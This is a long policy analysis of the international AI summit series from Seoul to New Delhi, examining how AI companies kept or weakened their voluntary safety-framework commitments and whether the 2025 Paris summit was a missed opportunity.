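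Government.nl, the Dutch government's website, has the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agree to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. The new text is much stronger than the 2025 statement on four of the five points in the table, but it still has no risk thresholds.

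Its signatories credit several earlier efforts, including the companies' Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN Security Council meeting, but not the 2025 Paris statement. That omission is a fairly frank concession from the government that wrote it, though much had also changed in 21 months.

Britain signed this time, according to the Dutch list of signatories, which names nine governments and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six governments and omits Britain, but the Dutch list is probably more reliable because the Netherlands signed. The United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

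The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a think tank that works on major risks from AI, told Stanciuc's outlet that the declaration was too weak, in large part because it set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had been even less impressed by the summit in New Delhi that February, where governments arranged their declaration under seven "chakras". Its newsletter covered that summit under the title *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

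## The charge that company safety promises were not followed up

The Paris statement merely noted the promises that AI companies had made in Seoul, although the companies' safety frameworks and the governments' proposals on risk thresholds were both due by then. Critics complained that the summit ended without any public check on who had met these commitments. Just over half of the companies had published something, in some cases with very little detail, and the governments had presented no proposals.

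### What the companies had promised

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government last updated its list.

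According to the text that the UK government published, each company promised to:

1. assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it had chosen them
3. describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, including protection against theft of the model
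4. set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or release the model at all
5. assign people and money to this work, and tell the public how it was going.

For example, a developer worried about biological weapons would set a limit on how much help a model could give a novice, test each model against that limit, and hold back any model that exceeded it until its safeguards worked. Thresholds had to be clear enough to tell whether a model had crossed them, so a general promise to be careful was not enough.

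The text also gave companies wide discretion. It did not list severe risks, so each company could choose its own. Companies could withhold commercially sensitive details from the public. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks, so a company that consulted nobody could comply by saying so. Nobody had the job of collecting or judging the frameworks. The only deadline was the Paris summit, which, as the next meeting in the series, was the obvious occasion for governments to see what companies had produced.

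### What the governments had promised

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that under the two promises, companies would set levels of risk beyond which "they won't release their models", and countries would "set thresholds where risks become severe". Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to set these thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society. They thought the criteria might include a model's abilities, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how many people it would reach.

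The companies' side of the plan depended partly on governments. Companies were to take advice from their home governments when setting thresholds, and to keep the thresholds in line with any relevant international agreements. Alongside the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommended a consensus on the risks of advanced AI and a joint effort to develop risk standards. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the summit produced no common approach to the safety of advanced AI. That left each company to decide for itself how much risk to accept.

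### Who had published by the deadline

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) has the best record of publication dates. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of every company's framework. Comparing Zhu's dates with the lists of signatories shows that 11 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 11 February 2025, including 10 of the original 16.

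| First framework | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul commitments | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| The week before the summit | Meta (3 February), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February) |
| During the summit | xAI, draft only (10 February), Cohere (11 February) |
| After the summit | Nvidia (17 February) |
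| None | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, TII, Zhipu AI |

The last row follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which treats two of the eight as partial cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a plan for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Sources also disagree about Zhipu. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reported that the company, by then called Z.ai, had published a framework and was still putting it into practice.

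Six of the eleven frameworks appeared in the nine days up to the close of the summit, and Google DeepMind released a revised version of its own on 4 February. In the previous eight months, only Naver and Magic had published a first framework. The deadline prompted companies that cared about it to publish, but new frameworks stopped appearing almost immediately after it passed. Nvidia published six days late, and in September 2026 Zhu still counted only twelve developers with a framework. The companies that missed the deadline had little reason to hurry, since nobody at the summit had asked where their frameworks were.

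The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, tried to hold the original sixteen companies to account by grading them in a public tracker. It announced the results on 19 February. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met the commitment. Six got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. Only six of the sixteen had published nothing, so at least four of the ten must have published a framework that the graders considered incomplete.

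### What one framework amounted to

Meta's framework shows how hard it was to judge whether a company had kept its promise. The Center for AI Policy commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments, but The Midas Project listed it among the failures.

Meta started from six catastrophic outcomes, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. It then described "threat scenarios", the ways an attacker might cause each outcome, and identified the abilities a model would need to help. The risk level depended on how much the model helped. A model that would "uniquely enable" an attack was critical risk, and Meta promised to stop developing it if the risk could not be reduced. A model that gave an attacker significant help was high risk, and Meta would not release it until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

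This was close to the terms of the Seoul text. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that Meta's framework had eight of the nine elements and lacked only a timetable for testing.

But almost every part of it had a loophole. If a rival had already released a model that could plan the same attack, Meta's model would not be the only one to enable it, so on a literal reading the critical level would not apply. Several developers measure risk against their competitors in this way, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that standards across the industry could weaken together as a result. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Meta gave examples of safeguards but no fixed set that a dangerous model must have. Meta promised protection against theft only as far as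 this was "commercially practicable". The Center for AI Policy also criticised the framework for covering only misuse, though the companies had not promised to cover every risk that ministers named in Seoul.

Meta could also change the rules by itself. By 28 March 2025 it had replaced the document with a new text under the same version number. Zhu found that the original applied to models that match or exceed the most capable ones, while the replacement applied only to models that exceed them. A full revision in April 2026 changed the response to high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", though Meta still required strong evidence that the safeguards would withstand attack. Meta announced this change, and the same revision added 57 new commitments.

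Some companies met the deadline with much less. xAI's draft outlined thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk, but this wording stops short of a promise to use them. Cohere wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code. METR found no thresholds for severe risks or conditions for halting work in Cohere's framework. METR still counted both companies as having published.

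By a stricter count, based on METR's comparison, only six of the original sixteen companies had both thresholds and conditions for halting a model's release and development. The six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which included most of the leading Western developers of the time. But this count does not measure how good these elements were. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, which the thresholds were meant to do.

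### What the critics wanted done about it

Each critic made only part of the complaint, and the demand for a public accounting came mainly from campaign groups. Before the summit, the Future of Life Institute asked the French hosts to collect and publish the frameworks. Afterwards, The Midas Project checked whether companies had kept their promises, work it thought others should share. Jimmy Pham, its programme manager, said that governments and civil society had to make sure companies were not "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they failed to keep.

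The missing thresholds bothered Transformer and the Centre for Future Generations, which both wanted governments to agree on what counted as too dangerous.

Amodei called for enforcement, though he asked for less than some people assumed. In his statement on the Anthropic website, he welcomed the commitments of "over 16" companies without mentioning that many of them had published nothing. He wrote that governments "need to enforce the transparency of these plans". Under such a rule, a company could have a weak plan as long as it published the plan. The outside testing he also requested would make it harder to rely on a weak plan, and Tegmark's compulsory tests would have gone further.

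On the day the companies signed in Seoul, Bengio said he was pleased but that the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

At the first summit, at Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them still had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

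### The case for leaving it voluntary

A defender of the summit can point out that the Seoul process achieved a good deal. Three companies had safety frameworks when the first sixteen signed the commitments, and twelve had them a month after Paris. Even The Midas Project called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and praised several companies for taking biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models seriously. Stelling and colleagues thought the low scores might be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. They also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the published frameworks gave weaker companies something to learn from.

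The commitments were also explicitly voluntary, and the companies had said that their approaches might change as the science developed. If the summit had punished signatories for falling short, it would have discouraged other companies from signing.

This is a good argument against penalties, but it does not explain the lack of a public list. The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by a date they set themselves. Reading out the names of those that had done so would have broken no agreement and taken little effort, but it would have embarrassed the hosts. Mistral, the company that France most wanted to promote, was among those without a framework. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Mistral offered only moderation of user inputs, with no tests of what its models could do. TII belongs to Abu Dhabi, and the United Arab Emirates had just promised to invest heavily in France. There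 is no evidence that France's support for Mistral or the Emirati investment shaped the programme, but neither gave the organisers a reason to identify the companies that had broken their promise.

Publishing safety commitments also does not show whether a company keeps them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that compliance often remained unclear, and that Anthropic and G42 had gone furthest by committing to commission outside reviews. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability under the companies' voluntary promises as "failing", because the companies report on themselves and no outsider verifies the reports.

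### How the promises changed

The companies had also agreed in Seoul to explain publicly any change in their approach and the reasons for it. Zhu tested something close to this by comparing successive versions of the frameworks, commitment by commitment, and checking the changes against each company's public explanation. The eight revisions that came with some public explanation contained 392 significant changes. The explanations gave no information about 30% of these changes and only a vague idea of another 34%. xAI gave no explanation for any of its four revisions.

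Across the twelve revisions Zhu traced, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Companies were also more likely to say nothing about changes that weakened a commitment than about changes that strengthened one. AI models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When other models repeated the work on a sample, they differed somewhat on which explanations counted as vague or clear, but their results showed the same pattern.

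A weaker commitment is not always a broken promise, since some early rules turned out to be impractical. For example, Amodei's company, Anthropic, used to have a policy of pausing the training of a sufficiently capable model until it had the right security in place. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay development if it was well ahead of its competitors, and only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead. It explained that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Anthropic, which had the highest grade, had concluded that it could not promise to stop alone while its rivals carried on. This supports what Bengio said in 2024, because only a law could bind the rivals too.

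### The laws that took up the demand

Starting five months after the summit closed, legislators did much of what the critics had wanted from it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares the three main sets of rules.

| Rules | Date | What developers have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Write a safety framework before putting a model on the market, give it to the EU's AI Office, report serious incidents | In use; signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind those who do not sign |
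| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents that threaten lives within 24 hours | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Publish a framework and carry it out, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Signed, but not among the rules that Zhu counted as having legal force in September 2026 |

SB 53 is the closest to what Amodei requested in Paris, and it goes a little further by requiring developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a leading AI company. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company has promised only that it "may consider" pausing, it is hard to prove that it broke its promise.

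The EU's rules are more demanding about what a framework must contain. Signatories of the code have to cover four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Meta could not meet that standard with a framework limited to misuse. Signatories must also define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and estimate when they expect their models to reach it. A company that refuses to sign has to show the AI Office another way that it complies with the AI Act.

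Both sets of rules also address quiet revisions, though not very well. California gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a significant change. Under the EU code, developers record how and why the framework changed in a changelog, and must send each update to the AI Office within five business days. Zhu objects that a company can satisfy both with a general explanation that leaves out individual changes. Companies omitted or only vaguely described 60% of significant changes when explaining revisions completed before 2026, and 67% when explaining later ones. There were too few revisions to judge the laws' effect, but companies show no sign so far of becoming more open.

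The federal government may override American state AI laws. A presidential executive order of December 2025 targeted them, though Zhang and colleagues say that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress. China, home to three of the eight signatories without a framework on METR's list (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu), has no equivalent law. Its regulators already require assessments before a public release, mostly for harmful content and security, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that they make frameworks compulsory too.

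None of these laws does what the ministers planned in Seoul. Under both the EU code and SB 53, developers still set their own thresholds, and governments check whether they have done so.

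## Whether the summit could have delivered what the critics wanted

When Amodei and Bengio called the summit a missed opportunity, they implied that governments could have agreed on something stronger in February 2025 and that someone chose not to try. They also implied that a stronger agreement would have changed what companies or states did, and that the opportunity would be hard to recover later. Neither man argued these points, which is understandable in a short statement, but all of them are open to doubt.

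### What Washington would have accepted

The biggest obstacle was the change of government in the United States. Computer Weekly reported that President Trump took office on 20 January and revoked an executive order that had required AI developers to share safety test results with the government. His administration was unlikely to accept a similar duty from an international summit three weeks later.

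DeepSeek released R1, its cheap and capable reasoning model, on the same day, and China suddenly looked like a much closer rival. According to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*, the race between the United States and China was driving the shift away from safety. But the French agenda had already taken shape in 2024, so R1's release can't explain it, though it may have made the agenda more popular.

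Vance set out the new American position in a speech on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His four main points were that American AI would remain the world's gold standard and other countries should choose the United States as their partner, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that it would create jobs for American workers.

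He was hardest on Europe. He complained about the EU's rules on online misinformation and the cost to small firms of complying with its privacy law, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies. He said AI needed reliable power plants and chip factories.

Vance contradicted Amodei on jobs. He said AI "will never replace human beings", and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. But the two men held similar views on chips. Vance promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

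According to *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted online by lmmx (2025), Vance ended with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but had served liberty in the right hands, and he thought the same of AI. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025). He ranked safety below opportunity, which is a milder position than his critics often attribute to him, but it left little room for a safety agreement.

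Vance's passage on theft and misuse suggests that the only agreement his government might have considered was a pact among allies to keep powerful models away from terrorists and hostile states. He also told the audience that partnering with authoritarian regimes never pays off in the long term. Britain wanted more on national security too. But China was at the summit, and a text strong enough on security to attract the United States would have been aimed partly at China.

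In February 2026 the United States signed the next summit's declaration, in New Delhi, which was entirely voluntary. Washington may therefore be open to non-binding cooperation even though it opposes global rules, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests. In November 2026, however, it declined to sign France's second declaration, which named loss of control, even though the evidence of danger was far stronger than it had been at the Paris summit. So the American objection was probably to the subject as well as to binding rules, and better drafting in February 2025 would not have overcome it.

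### What was possible without the Americans

If a stronger agreement had to include the United States, the critics could not have gotten what they wanted. But the United States didn't sign the Paris statement either, so the hosts would have lost little by putting more about safety in it. Whose consent was needed also varied widely from one demand to another.

| What critics wanted | Who had to agree | Prospects in February 2025 |
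|---|---|---|
| A main-stage session on the International AI Safety Report | The hosts | Good |
| A public list of companies that had published safety frameworks | The hosts | Good |
| A warning about catastrophic harm in the Paris statement | The signatories | Good; France, India and China had accepted one at Bletchley |
| A progress report on risk thresholds, with a new date | The governments that had promised them in Seoul | Fair |
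| Agreed risk thresholds | Governments with leading developers, above all the United States | Poor |
| Compulsory tests before release | National legislatures and the EU | Poor; at best a promise to legislate |
| Joint controls on chips | The few countries that make advanced chips or the machines for them | None at a summit that included China |
| Proof that an AI system is safe | Governments could require it, but no developer could supply it | None |

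The ratings are judgments, but the pattern is fairly clear. The hosts could have met the modest demands alone or with partners who had already agreed to similar wording, but they could not have met the demands that would have constrained developers most.

Governments would have struggled to agree on thresholds even with a friendlier White House. They had given themselves less than nine months to decide how much help with a biological weapon was too much for an AI model to give, and most of the companies had not decided this for their own models. Political crises in France and South Korea took up some of that time. The French government fell in December 2024. The same month, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, who had co-chaired the leaders' session in Seoul, declared martial law, and he was soon impeached. This left South Korea, which had the most obvious interest in following up the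 Seoul promises, unsure who would represent it in Paris.

### Who chose not to try

The organisers had a reasonable case for their agenda. Bouverot said before the summit that AI companies had already made plenty of commitments, and that France would try to make these fit together instead of asking for new ones. She wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed, and she saw no evidence yet that AI might escape human control. She also thought one summit couldn't solve everything. Macron thought Europe risked adopting too many rules. Some researchers had complained that fears of extinction at Bletchley drew attention away from discrimination and disinformation, which were already hurting people, and most of the world's governments had no part in the main AI initiatives. eTrade for all called the summit a success because it rebalanced the risks under discussion and clarified the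 debate. Bengio himself fully supported the aim of spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries.

This is a good defence of a wider agenda, but not of everything the hosts left out. If the plan was to build on existing commitments, the natural first step was to check whether companies had kept them. According to RUSI, the programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised safety frameworks in time for Paris. The summit therefore fell short of Bouverot's own standard as well as Amodei's.

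France could also have pursued safety through the agenda it preferred. Before the summit, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested that countries might promise to follow good safety practice in return for help with AI. The founders of Current AI could have tried something like that. Russell suspected that the hosts were not interested. He thought the downgrading of safety looked like a signal to companies that France would not impose obligations on them.

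The hosts therefore bear most of the blame for the programme, because they had settled its outline before Trump won the 2024 election or DeepSeek released R1. The US government is more to blame for the lack of a joint text with any force.

The other participants share some of the blame. At Bletchley, ten governments and the EU had issued a separate statement on safety testing alongside the main declaration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this as a habit of the summit series, with a large track that included China and a smaller one for American allies. Britain, Canada, Japan or the EU could have proposed a side statement in Paris without French permission, but none came out of the summit. Few leaders seem to have wanted one, and Macron may have understood this better than his critics did. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, told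 Stanford HAI that the summit marked a major shift from risk and safety to opportunity and national self-interest. OpenAI's executives had noticed much the same in their private meetings.

### What summit agreements change

Even if the hosts had tried harder and got every item in the top half of the table, it is unclear whether anyone would have behaved differently.

The fullest case for the summits, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), came out shortly before Paris. It credited the first two summits with three achievements. They dealt with the most capable AI systems, which no other forum did. They met regularly, so governments could set a task at one meeting and expect results at the next. They also pushed governments and companies to act, partly by giving safety teams more influence inside the companies. The 30 co-authors included Bengio, a Future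 of Life Institute adviser and Google DeepMind staff, and the organisers of earlier summits had contributed, so the paper came from people with reason to think well of the series.

The record supports the critics on deadlines, because companies rushed to publish frameworks as the Paris deadline approached and almost stopped publishing them once it passed. A new deadline for the companies that missed the first would probably have produced a few more frameworks, though some might have been as thin as Cohere's.

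Government promises have been less durable. Summits give states an occasion to make announcements, and the Biden administration issued its executive order on AI just before Bletchley. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. Institutions have lasted better. The American safety institute that followed Bletchley was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and still convened the international network of institutes in 2026, according to Brookings.

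Summit texts seem to matter most when somebody later turns them into law. Velasco and colleagues noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the earlier commitments. If governments had agreed even rough thresholds in Paris, the drafters could have copied them instead of leaving the choice to developers. The lack of thresholds is the most plausible loss from the summit, but they were also the hardest item to get. The easier items would mostly have kept up pressure and expectations, which has some value but much less than the phrase "missed opportunity" suggests.

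There is also evidence against expecting much from the summit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on AI security, judged in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that the Seoul commitments had limited practical impact because companies kept them unevenly.

### A separate track for safety

Velasco and colleagues thought the series relied too much on its hosts. Britain and South Korea knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI, but later hosts might not. They proposed two tracks. In the first, a core group of countries with advanced AI industries or expertise would meet the leading developers to discuss how to govern the most capable systems. The host would run the second track, on AI in the public interest, and could invite whomever it liked.

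Several other changes were meant to stop a new host from starting again from nothing:

- a small permanent staff that stayed on from one summit to the next
- coordination between the previous, current and next hosts
- a choice of host two years in advance
- technical meetings between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises.

Under these rules, the core group would have set the safety agenda for Paris, and France would have found it harder to let the thresholds lapse. But the proposal gave each host the final say over what its summit produced, so a determined host could have blocked the results. The rules would not have changed the American position. A group of AI powers that chose its own members would also have annoyed the governments France and India were trying to bring in, even with a second track for them.

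The proposal does point to a drawback of the French agenda that the critics missed. Velasco and colleagues warned that a summit with a very broad scope could get entangled in other disputes, such as the regulation of social media, and this is more or less what happened. The only AI risk the Paris signatories promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", and Vance used his speech to attack European rules on misinformation as censorship. A narrower text on biological weapons and cyberattacks would have avoided that argument, though it probably would not have won American support. France's wider agenda was supposed to attract more countries, but it gave Washington extra reasons to refuse.

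### What happened in New Delhi

If Paris had merely postponed the work on safety, the next host could have resumed it. That host was India, which held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The Bletchley summit had 100 attendees, while Brookings put attendance in New Delhi at 300,000.

The New Delhi declaration had more support than the Paris statement but contained even less about risk. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar, later counted 91 endorsers in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). China, Russia, Iran and Israel signed, as did every member of the G7, including the two countries that had refused in Paris.

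A text that all of these governments could accept was bound to require little of them. The New Delhi text uses "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk" or "safety". The Paris signatories had at least called for AI to be "safe" and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The governments in New Delhi recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry. They also welcomed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone may use.

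AI companies signed a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) explains that there were two. Companies would publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also improve how they test their models in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these don't cover severe risks or holding back a dangerous model.

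Amodei had asked in Paris for three subjects to lead the next summit's agenda, and the results in New Delhi matched his list unevenly. He got a good part of what he wanted on jobs, since the promise to publish usage data closely resembles the Anthropic Economic Index. On chips, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure semiconductor supply chains against China, but it did so on the sidelines of the summit. The official texts contain almost nothing on the security risks of AI, which the press had taken to be his whole complaint.

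The Future of Life Institute (2024) got less of what it wanted. It had wanted the Paris summit to build a common understanding of severe risks, chiefly loss of control, and to secure a strong political commitment to new safety standards. It also wanted the summit series to remain the forum where all the major governments, including China, discussed AI safety. The New Delhi summit brought those governments together and got their signatures, but on subjects other than AI safety.

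### What the critics said in New Delhi

The critics of Paris were gentler this time, at least about the host. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Amodei told the summit India had an "absolutely central role" in the opportunities and risks of AI. He repeated his warnings about misuse, autonomous behaviour and lost jobs, and offered to work with the Indian government on testing models for security threats. He does not seem to have called this summit a missed opportunity, although its official results on safety were weaker than those of Paris.

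Anthropic had just opened an office in Bengaluru, and India was its second-largest market, so he had a commercial reason to be polite. He was also speaking as a guest, and guests rarely attack their host's programme. In June he did call the summit "extremely disorganised", according to The Wire's *'Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands'*, but he was explaining why he and Altman had not held hands for a group photograph, and he said all international summits were like that.

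*Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Bengio got stuck in traffic on his way to an event about his report and addressed the guests at the Canadian Embassy over a blurry video link. In an interview that week, he said that countries that could no longer trust a partner for their AI should be preparing a "Plan B", because nobody should want a world divided between two hegemons. His emphasis had changed since Paris, where he had asked world leaders in general to take the risks seriously. A year later, he was thinking about what countries could do if the two largest AI powers would not help.

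Russell cautiously welcomed the company commitments. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan, and he hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. But he was still angry with governments. He told AFP that they were guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*.

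Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, made the complaint closest to the one about Paris. He said people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but none of this had reached the official outcome. The executives on stage expected rapid progress. IAPS reported that Altman said early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away and that Hassabis thought AGI could come within five years.

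### Whether the chance came back

The New Delhi summit supports the critics' view that Paris was a turning point, and some policymakers there told Nolan that it followed naturally from Paris, where the move from governance to commerce had begun. But India had its own reasons to care most about access and investment, and the American delegation was even firmer than Vance had been. Its leader, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. A stronger text in Paris might have given Indian officials something to build on, but it would not have obliged them to use it.

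Part of what the critics wanted has since happened elsewhere. The EU and California turned the companies' safety plans into legal duties within a year of the summit, and France persuaded eight other governments to sign a serious safety declaration in November 2026. These efforts reach most of the leading Western developers. But no meeting since Bletchley has produced a warning about catastrophic risk signed by both the United States and China. The Paris hosts probably could not have persuaded the Trump administration to sign one, so it is hard to say they missed an opportunity.

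The critics' stronger complaint is about delay. Twenty-one months passed between the two French declarations, and if Amodei's forecast is roughly right, that was a large share of the time governments had to prepare. But the second declaration followed a series of alarming events, and France might have found fewer willing partners before them.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), again co-authored by Bengio, observed that Switzerland will at least have had more time to prepare than some earlier hosts, because the organisers have started naming future hosts in advance. IAPS thought that choosing a country known for building consensus might help. It also reported plans for scientists to update a shared list of AI safety research priorities at a separate meeting in Singapore.

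Critics who want a change of direction in Geneva do not all want the same change. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) calls for a course correction that would give companies less influence and give more to the civil society groups that had been kept out in New Delhi. The Swiss could make all these changes and still leave the risks of frontier models off the agenda.
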